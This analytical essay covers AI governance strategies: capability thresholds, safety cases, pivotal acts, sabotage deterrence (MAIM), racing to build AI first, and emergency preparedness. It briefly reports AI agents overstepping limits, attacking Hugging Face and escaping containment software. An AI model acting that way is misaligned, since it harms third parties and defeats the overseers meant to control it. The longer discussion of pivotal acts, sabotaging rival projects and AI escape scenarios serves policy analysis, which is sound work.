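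An invented example shows how a test can lose its value. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass an easy test 99 per cent of the time, and a harmless one 90 per cent. On a hard test, the figures would be 80 per cent and 5 per cent.

| Test | Chance that the model is dangerous if it passes | Chance that it is dangerous if it fails |
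|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32% | 4% |
| Hard | 87% | 8% |

The easy test is useful while models fail it, because a failure is very reassuring. Once they all pass, passing hardly moves the estimate from 30 per cent. A hard test can reveal more, but in biology it may take people months of laboratory work.

When Anthropic can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it applies the protections anyway. It acknowledges that its own uncertainty makes it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

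The shared limits OpenAI proposed in November would depend even more on measurement. OpenAI would base them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because they come from the company's internal code.

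### Thresholds that developers revise

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and has changed it four times since. In 2025 it had two levels, and a model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic removed that level in February 2026. Under the July 2026 version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

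Doubling the speed means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much compute and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

The July revision also covers a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it by the same amount. Overall progress would then look steady, and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It argues that there could be good reason to expect a steady trend to continue. That is reasonable while the shortage lasts, but if it ended suddenly, progress could accelerate before anyone had applied the protections. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

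Developers revise the protections too. In May 2025, the month it first activated a set of safeguards called ASL-3, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It explained that people seeking biological weapons were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees would be able to steal it anyway. This may well be right, and companies should change their rules when they learn something. But when a company writes its own rules, outsiders find it hard to tell whether it is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

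### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risks acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the protections were not ready. It removed the commitment in version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic now argues that if one company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

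Anthropic also doubted that it could provide the strongest protections alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The old promise was weaker than many people thought, because from the second version onwards a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. Google DeepMind notes in its framework that some measures will protect society only if other developers adopt them too.

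Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, but only for models past the automated research threshold.

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay as needed to contain the risk, for as long as it kept a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. It would then delay until its own protections were at least as good.

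Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when competitive pressure to continue would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Both promises depend on the automated research threshold, so each time Anthropic redefines the threshold, it also changes when they apply.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, because they thought the policy change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They later came to view it more favourably, because they had never considered a pause likely and prefer an honest policy to a commitment that the company would not follow in practice.

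They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. If crossing a threshold could force a company to stop, its staff have a reason not to declare that a model has crossed it. Any if-then commitment with severe consequences has this problem. A company can weaken the incentive by making the consequences milder, but then the commitment protects people less.

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with published safety goals and regular risk reports. One goal was to build a system that finds ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. Its policy requires outside review of a risk report only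 if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests a review.

Anthropic has still delayed its work since dropping the pledge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei calls this winter's six-week delay proactive. So the company delayed training without a trigger, whereas OpenAI's highest trigger led it to restrict a release.

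### What triggers have in their favour

Unlike a cap, a trigger restricts a model only when there is evidence that the particular model is dangerous. Suppose that 10 of the next 100 models are dangerous. A cap that blocked all 100 would deprive people of 90 harmless models. If developers instead used tests that detect 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless ones, they would restrict 9 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones, and miss 1 dangerous model.

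They could also restrict every model whose danger they could not rule out. They might then detect 99 per cent of the dangerous models but flag 40 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of every thousand models tested, they would restrict 360 harmless ones and miss one dangerous one. Whether this is good enough depends on what a missed model could do. An occasional miss may be tolerable if the model could help criminals steal money, but even one in a thousand may be too many if it could cause human extinction. This helps to explain why people who expect extinction tend to prefer caps.

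Triggers have also changed what companies do. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers, and that it could implement its ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. Within months of the policy's publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced their own frameworks. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it admits that this mostly did not happen.

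### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Other industries have used them for decades. Britain began requiring them from operators of offshore oil platforms after the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people.

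By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases of its own. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. During research, when OpenAI is least certain how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. After that, it relies more on the model's alignment and on controls over what the model can do. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

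A developer that must make a safety case has to wait when test results are ambiguous, whereas a simple if-then commitment lets it continue until a test reveals a danger. Anthropic moved towards safety cases in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that its models were far enough from its thresholds. In its current policy, it recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety, because it found lists of required controls too rigid.

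A safety case can still be badly wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had failed to identify the danger. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for more than 30 years. An AI developer whose earlier models have caused no catastrophe could easily make the same assumption about its next one.

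Much therefore depends on who judges the argument. Anthropic accepts that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether its own assessments are adequate, but its board and oversight trust must also approve any report that relies heavily on comparisons with riskier rivals.

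### Building until a trigger is met

An if-then commitment tends to justify continued development until a model meets a trigger. A company that has found no dangerous ability can present its next training run as responsible, and it can test the next model only after building it. If anyone asks the company to stop earlier, it can reply that the evidence does not yet justify stopping.

Meeting the trigger may not stop development either. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, yet the company started releasing Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached it. By then OpenAI was deciding which protections Astra needed, no longer whether anyone should build such a model. This is sensible if the protections work, but people who doubt that they do will find no level in the framework at which the developer must abandon a model.

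Triggers also apply to one model at a time, although some of the danger may come from how quickly models follow one another. If a biological study takes longer than the gap between two models, the developer always gets results for the previous model. Anthropic seems to recognize this limitation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company said in an October roadmap that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of research, and that it plans a framework on this by 15 January 2027. The speed limits that Amodei wants for self-improving AI would apply even if none of a developer's models had crossed a threshold.

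## Pivotal acts, sabotage of rivals and building AI first

Pauses, caps and triggers all restrain people who are building AI. Some people who fear a catastrophe expect restraint to fail because they think somebody will eventually build a dangerous system, so they propose to act first. They might use an advanced AI to stop every other project, attack rival projects by more ordinary means, or build frontier AI themselves before people they trust less do. Companies have been trying the third approach since 2015.

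### What a pivotal act is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, originally defined a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years from now. He kept the definition narrow because he expected people who wanted grants to call any useful work pivotal. A paper on driverless lorries and unemployment would not count just because it might help the economy, which might make countries friendlier and an AI arms race less likely. His example of an act that would count was an AI copying the brains of fifty researchers into computers and running them 10,000 times faster than normal. The researchers would still have to work out how to make AI safe, but they could do a century of research in less than four days.

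The term "pivotal act" now usually means a single large action, carried out with advanced AI, that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that such an act is necessary. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can.

1. People can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to.
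2. An agreement among the biggest developers only buys time, unless progress in both hardware and software stops all over the world.
3. A developer who builds something weak and harmless has not helped, since a careless rival will build something stronger a few months later. (A sponge is harmless too, he points out.)
4. The first developer with an AGI it can trust therefore has to use it to stop all the others, while there are still few of them.

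His usual illustration is "burn all GPUs", which means using tiny machines to find and destroy the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he would not do this. He believes that any act that would work is too extreme for politicians to discuss, so he chose an example slightly harder than necessary to show how powerful the AI would have to be. Leaving the real act unnamed protects him from indignant readers, but it also makes the proposal hard to judge, because nobody can weigh the act's side effects.

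Yudkowsky also denies that there are any weak pivotal acts, in which an AI too weak to be dangerous stops every other project, because anything able to do that could also kill everyone if it went wrong. A commenter on *Pivotal act intentions* says that an AI that could safely design and control the machines for a pivotal act seems hardly easier to build than one that is safe in general, though the appeal of a pivotal act was that a developer would only have to make an AI safe for one task. Another reader adds that melting the GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also stopped people from making new ones.

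### Critch's objection

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made the best-known case against such plans in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first lab with AGI should shut down the others by force. The methods he has in mind are hacking into competitors and destroying their data, wrecking their hardware with tiny robots, running automated media campaigns against them, and threatening any of these.

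Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one will probably build an unsafe AGI, but he does not think it follows that the first lab to build AGI must stop the others by itself. Before it has AGI, a lab will probably develop other abilities that surprise people, and it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who did not believe in the danger. Those outsiders could then help to regulate the technology.

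Critch also thinks that the harm starts long before anyone carries out the act. A lab with such a plan has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions will not want to work with it, and its staff will trust each other less as it grows. If the lab obtains a powerful tool, they will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them. Employees also change jobs and talk, and competitors who hear of the plan will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they will take more risks to reach AGI first. The intention alone would therefore make the race more dangerous, even if the lab never came close to AGI. Massumi says that pre-emption brings about what it is supposed to stop, and Critch describes a way this could happen that does not depend on any theory of affect.

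He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but that AGI developers should not be the people planning to do it.

Several readers thought Critch had assumed away the difficulty of getting others to act. One wrote that people who discuss pivotal acts imagine a world in which most organisations are not worried about extinction, and that in that world "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked why a demonstration would persuade governments to prevent dangerous AI when they had not even banned gain-of-function research, in which virologists make pathogens more contagious or more harmful to study them. The events of 2026 give Critch some support, since alarming demonstrations did lead OpenAI and Anthropic to halt training and ask for common rules. But the halts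 were voluntary and short, which is roughly what Wentworth would have expected.

The blogger Scott Alexander took a position in between. He agreed that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but he argued that a lab that unexpectedly became able to commit one should perhaps do so. The lab would have learned that AGI had arrived, that others were close behind, and that existing regulation was too weak, since it had not stopped the lab. Alexander doubted that a norm of acting in that situation would speed up the race, because well-meaning labs should be equally happy for any of them to get there first. The industry's history casts some doubt on this, since the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI, a lab that had promised to benefit all of humanity, and then competed with it.

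In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch suggests spreading the work among many states and companies. His example is an "AI immune system", in which a much more secure internet includes a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. An institution would be committing a pivotal act if it imposed this system on the world alone, but he thinks people would be less alarmed if states and companies each installed a part of it.

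Yudkowsky asked in reply who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague," he wrote. Another reader noted that if the pulses came from explosive warheads, a false alarm would mean a missile strike, possibly on China or Russia. These are good objections to the immune system, but Yudkowsky's complaint about vagueness applies equally to a pivotal act that its advocate declines to specify.

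A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* would drop the term altogether because it nudges people towards heroic actions, and people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways.

### How dangerous may the rescue be?

Alexander thought that a lab could decide whether to act by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. It should compare the chance that its own AI is misaligned (*q* in the calculation about Iraq) with the chance that someone else will build a misaligned one if it waits (*p*). Almost any other loss is small beside extinction, so the act makes sense only if *q* is lower than *p*.

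Yudkowsky is unusually frank about the *q* he would tolerate. He would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He would accept so high a risk because he thinks people are otherwise almost certain to die. The table takes 50 per cent as the risk of acting and, for simplicity, treats both disasters as equally bad.

| Chance of catastrophe if nobody acts (*p*) | Chance that the act causes one (*q*) | Effect of acting |
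|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | Risk falls by 45 points |
| 50% | 50% | No change |
| 10% | 50% | Risk rises by 40 points |

The choice therefore depends almost entirely on how likely a catastrophe is without the act, which is exactly what people disagree about.

The two probabilities also tend to move together, because both depend on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, *p* is high because rivals will probably fail at it, but the lab planning the pivotal act will probably fail too. If it is easy, *q* is low, but the rivals may well succeed without being stopped. The argument works best when one lab is much better at alignment than the others and knows it, though labs will be tempted to believe this about themselves.

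Alexander asked whether there was any reason to expect labs to make systematic mistakes in this calculation. Even if they don't, they face what Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose that acting would be a mistake, and that each of five labs has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to act. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A lab that is alone in wanting to act should take that as evidence that it has miscalculated.

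### Bombing a data centre

In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted a worldwide, indefinite ban on large training runs, with a cap on compute that governments would lower as algorithms improved. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, governments should be less afraid of war than of letting it continue, and should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

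After the essay caused an outcry, he explained that he meant force used by states, under a treaty and under conditions known in advance, and that violence by individuals would be wrong and would not work.

A year earlier he had written that people can't just decide not to build AGI, but he had allowed one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software. The *Time* essay asked governments to attempt that halt, so it is less of a reversal than it looks. Later treaty drafts set detailed limits on chips and training, and also keep force as a last resort.

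Although an airstrike is far more violent than a research programme, this proposal is precaution in Anderson's sense and fits pre-emption badly. Officials would first identify a particular building where someone was breaking a particular rule, then try to halt the work there from outside. The strike would resemble the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 more than the invasion of 2003. A lawyer would probably call it preventive, since a data centre under construction is not an imminent attack.

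Force used as a precaution can create new dangers. In June 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined effort to build a nuclear weapon. A government that lost a data centre to an attack might likewise rebuild in smaller, hidden sites, and chips are easier to hide than a reactor.

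### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Yudkowsky wanted states to use force to uphold a treaty. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. It argues that the threat of force could restrain states without a treaty. A state that builds superintelligence may dominate its rivals, or it may lose control of the system and they may die. Both outcomes are intolerable to the rivals, so they have a reason to wreck the project if it seems close to succeeding, and a state that knows this has a reason not to start.

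They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already approaching it. The threatened attacks range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical damage to data centres.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the threat of sabotage alone could be enough to deter dangerous projects. If it is, nobody sabotages anything, and MAIM is deterrence, which Anderson lists as a separate logic from his main three. If the threat fails, someone has to halt a rival's project by force, and the attack counts as precaution, like an airstrike on a treaty-breaker. One measure proposed to keep MAIM stable, putting data centres far from cities, belongs to preparedness, because it would reduce deaths in an attack without helping to prevent one.

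The Center for AI Safety writes of "preventive sabotage", while *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says states would threaten to "preemptively sabotage" the same projects. The two terms can mislead readers, because prevention and pre-emption differ in legal usage, and which one applies depends on how close the rival is to succeeding.

The weakest part of MAIM may be judging how close a rival is to superintelligence. In the Cold War, each side could expect to notice a nuclear attack, and deterrence required only that it be able to strike back afterwards. Under MAIM, a state has to act before a rival builds superintelligence, based on its own estimate of the rival's research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. A better algorithm wouldn't show up in satellite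 photographs of a data centre. A state could miss a breakthrough, or bomb a data centre that was training something harmless.

Bad intelligence changes the balance between *p* and *q*. Suppose that a rival's project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and that an attack would halve it, because the rival would partly rebuild. The attack removes 5 percentage points of risk, so it is worth making if it has a 3 per cent chance of starting an equally catastrophic war. But if the attackers are right about what is in the target building only half the time, the average benefit falls to 2.5 points while the risk of war stays at 3 per cent or increases, and the attack does more harm than good.

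The break-ins of 2026 add the risk that a state will mistake an attack by AI agents for sabotage by a rival. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If a similar swarm had broken into a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing could easily have taken it for the start of an American sabotage campaign, and nobody in Washington would have known enough to correct them.

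The policy analyst Peter Wildeford is also sceptical. His *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* examines the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM largely by comparing it with the alternatives. They repeat that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If they are right, states will consider sabotage even without a published theory of it, and clear warnings and open data centres would at least reduce mistakes. This is a good argument for warnings and openness, but a less convincing reason to expect deterrence to hold, because a state that thinks superintelligence would make it safe from retaliation has a motive to work quickly and in secret.

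### Building it before someone worse does

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that "the answer is almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later, after Musk sued OpenAI, which the two had helped found in December 2015.

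In its launch announcement, OpenAI argued in milder terms that human-level AI could do great good or great damage, so it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. Its 2018 charter states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The charter also promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it.

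Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 on similar reasoning. The company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so studying them requires such models, and that a company at the frontier can influence the whole industry's norms and policies. Anthropic has called its position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

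Some people apply the same argument to countries. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the lead in AI, deny its adversaries the chips they need to catch up, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that support it. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote their paper partly to oppose this idea. They think China would not wait for such a project to succeed, and that an enormous American facility would invite the sabotage they describe.

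The Manhattan Project gives some reason for caution about building AI first. Leo Szilard and other physicists urged the American government to act because they feared a German bomb, which was reasonable in 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin discovered fission. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had captured documents showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly everybody else stayed and the work continued. Meanwhile, Soviet spies inside the project were sending Moscow information that helped the Soviet Union get a bomb sooner.

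### Making the thing one fears

Of all the proposals for dealing with AI, building it first probably fits Massumi's idea of pre-emption best. Someone who builds a dangerous technology to make it less dangerous takes part in the process that would produce the threat, rather than halting it from outside. They try to give the threat a better form before anyone else can give it a worse one. Anderson's example of making new viruses to help control infectious disease works in the same way.

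In 2011 two gain-of-function research teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, announced that they had made forms of H5N1 influenza that spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know which mutations to watch for in wild birds. A lab that builds a powerful AI model to study how it misbehaves can give much the same reason.

Critics of the influenza research asked about *q*, the chance of an accident. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani used American safety records to estimate that a laboratory of this kind has about two accidental infections in every thousand years of operation. At that rate, the chance of at least one infection among ten laboratories working for ten years is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. Most infections would not start a pandemic, but some could.

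The comparison no longer applies once developers release their models. Fouchier did not sell his virus, and his plan would have worked just as well if he had come second. An AI company that wants to set its industry's norms has to lead the industry, so it must attract customers and investors and produce a new model every few months.

The oral polio vaccine is a closer match, although polio was a determinate threat long before the vaccine existed. The vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can spread from vaccinated children to others and protect them too, so a mild version of the disease replaces the severe one. Where too few children are vaccinated, the weakened virus occasionally circulates long enough to regain its strength and paralyse people. In recent years such strains have caused more paralysis than wild polio. Health officials still have excellent grounds for having used the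 vaccine, because they can compare the millions of cases it prevented with the much smaller number it caused. AI developers have no comparable figures for the harm they might prevent or cause.

### Was it coming anyway?

The developers' defence rests on the claim that somebody would have built frontier AI without them. This claim has considerable support. Google had bought DeepMind, a lab that explicitly aimed to build general AI, nearly two years before OpenAI existed. Chips were getting cheaper, and researchers were publishing their methods. Today, if Anthropic closed, several companies in at least two countries would continue building frontier AI.

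But the claim that the technology will come anyway is partly self-fulfilling, in Merton's strict sense. If every developer continues because it expects the others to, the technology comes because they all believed it would. The people most worried about AI also contributed directly to its development. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* says that the AI safety community created the race. That is too strong, given how much money there was to be made, but fear of AI clearly helped to start some of the companies in the race.

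If safety researchers need time, a company that makes frontier AI arrive three years sooner has done harm, and it can't excuse that harm by saying that somebody would have built the AI eventually.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that if a careful lab stays out of the race, its rivals will build AGI with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. The careful lab's own AGI would carry a 10 per cent chance, but if the lab joins, it has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing first. The total risk then also depends on how the lab's presence affects its rivals, and the defence has to establish what that effect would be.

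| Risk from the rivals' AGI once the lab has joined | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 15%, because they copy its safety methods | 13.5% |
| 20%, no effect | 17% |
| 25%, because they hurry | 20.5% |
| 30%, because they hurry a lot | 24% |

If the lab stays out, the risk is 20 per cent. If it joins and pushes its rivals' risk above about 24 per cent, it does more harm than good, even though its own AGI would be half as dangerous as theirs. A lab that is safer than its rivals can therefore still increase the overall risk by joining, because the *q* of joining includes everything that other people do in response.

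The evidence is mixed. Other companies adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, which supports the first row of the table. But OpenAI, which had set out to be an alternative to Google, made Google move faster. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" and rushed out a competing product.

### Sorting the proposals

All of these proposals, except the advice on where to put data centres, are meant to prevent the feared event rather than limit its effects. They differ on Anderson's other criteria.

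| Proposal | Has anyone named a determinate threat? | Does it halt a process or start one? | Closest logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | A type of AI, but no particular project | It starts one, building an AGI, in order to halt all others | Pre-emption |
| Airstrike to enforce a treaty | Yes, a particular data centre | It halts one | Precaution |
| MAIM while the threat works | Yes, a rival's bid for superintelligence | Neither | Deterrence |
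| MAIM once the threat has failed | Yes, if the intelligence is good | It halts one | Precaution |
| Building frontier AI first | A type of AI, and sometimes a named rival | It starts one | Pre-emption |

Both proposals count as pre-emption because of the actions they involve and because the particular system each is trying to forestall does not exist yet. They fit the second column poorly, and would not qualify if pre-emption required a formless threat, because Yudkowsky describes in detail how an unaligned AGI might kill everyone and Altman named Google. Massumi's stronger claim, that there is no concrete danger to discover before the act, fits them less well each year, since researchers can now test actual models for the abilities and behaviour that worry them.

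A pivotal act consists of two acts with different logics. If an AGI burned every GPU, it would halt AI development from outside, like a very thorough precaution. Building the AGI is the pre-emptive part, and it creates most of the danger. People who debate whether it would be right to destroy other people's chips can easily overlook this.

### Acting alone, in secret and at once

Someone who accepts this reasoning will find it hard to wait for permission. The case for a pivotal act assumes that governments have failed, and the case for building first assumes that rivals can't be trusted, so asking governments or rivals to agree would defeat the purpose. Unlike a precautionary halt, which usually works better when more people join it, a lead in a race is worth less when more people have one.

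Pre-emption also encourages secrecy, for similar reasons. A lab that announced a plan to disable its competitors would give them time to defend themselves or have its staff arrested. Trying to build AI first has also made companies less open. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to colleagues that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". MAIM requires openness, because a state can't be deterred by a threat it hasn't heard, or reassured by a data centre it can't inspect. The same government might be tempted by both deterrence and pre-emption, although they require opposite policies on secrecy.

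The most far-reaching effect is on how people think about doing nothing. Anderson observes that inaction is not an option within a pre-emptive logic, and the AI proposals support his observation. One of Critch's opponents argued that ruling out extreme strategies in advance meant treating sounding weird as worse than human extinction. This argument leaves out the possibility that an extreme strategy could itself cause extinction, just as the 2002 National Security Strategy left out the risks of going to war.

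AI developers have sometimes been able to wait. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it did not want to speed up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Someone who believes in building first can say that holding back only gave a competitor the lead. A critic can answer that one company kept a frontier model private for several months without any disaster, and that the race sped up when another company released its own.

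## Planning for an AI emergency

Developers and governments use pauses, caps and safeguards to stop an AI disaster from happening. People who practise preparedness assume that one will happen anyway, and plan who would notice it, who would take charge and what they would need. (OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, despite its name, consists mostly of precautions.)

### Why not prepare for the likeliest disaster?

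Governments usually rank possible disasters by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those ranked highest. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues argued that this "predict-then-act" approach is poorly suited to AI, because new abilities can appear suddenly and AI systems fail in unexpected ways. Even the most likely scenario will probably not happen the way anyone imagined it.

Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but officials had not planned for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with COVID-19. The UK's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that assessors expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years. A new kind of AI failure has no track record from which to estimate its likelihood, so officials may leave it out without ever judging it safe.

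The example does not entirely discredit prediction. The register correctly listed a respiratory pandemic as a serious danger, but planners prepared for too narrow a version of it.

### From scenarios to capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues propose to start from what a government must be able to do. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Collect varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each class has three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, planners ask whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few people have the AI, and whether it acts without human approval. That gives eight combinations, and planners look for a scenario to fit each.
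2. List the capabilities a government might need. Each pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. The full list has 65.
3. Rate each capability in each scenario. Would it be useful? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? Planners then score how much it would help and how much harm it would do to others.
4. Choose a decision rule. A government might favour capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, or those that matter only in the worst cases.

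Planners look for varied scenarios because too many of one kind will skew the list of emergency capabilities they draw up. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind one American list involved terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism too.

The method doesn't completely avoid this problem. Suppose a capability helps in all of 8 cyberattack scenarios and none of 8 biological attack scenarios, so it is useful in 50 per cent of them. Adding 8 more cyberattack scenarios raises the figure to 67 per cent, although nothing in the world has changed. Mengesha and colleagues concede that the choice of scenarios is an implicit forecast.

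Their results so far come from a small pilot in which they rated 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. They judged that governments would have to develop 12 of the 13 in advance. The gap was widest for loss of control, where 62 per cent of the combinations of capability and scenario called for something a government could not improvise. The figure for cyberattacks was 36 per cent, because existing institutions can do some of the work.

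Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every decision rule. If that result holds, a government could start on both before people agree on how likely each disaster is. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive measures, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing deployed models qualified in 32 per cent, more than any other measure.

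Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 12 work together only 28 per cent of the time. For the whole response to be 90 per cent reliable, each capability would have to work about 99 per cent of the time. A government with most of the capabilities may therefore be little better off than one with none.

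### American readiness in 2024 and since

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, asked how well the US federal government could handle three emergencies: an AI escaping human control, foreign agents stealing a powerful model, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The government's National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI.

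In the first scenario, a company lets a model take over much of its AI research. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to tell. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommended regular interviews with employees, inspectors inside the companies and a hotline staffed by people who understand AI. They also wanted an emergency unit, written plans and regular drills. Their idea of preparedness is broader than Anderson's because it includes preventing emergencies. For example, they recommended protecting a model against theft, which is a precaution.

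Some preparations for an AI emergency now exist, though many are outside the federal government. California protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who are not government inspectors. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for federal incident response plans to cover AI. The evidence has changed more than the institutions have. In the 2024 scenario, tests show that a model can find flaws in the software used to contain it. In 2026 OpenAI's agents found such flaws and escaped.

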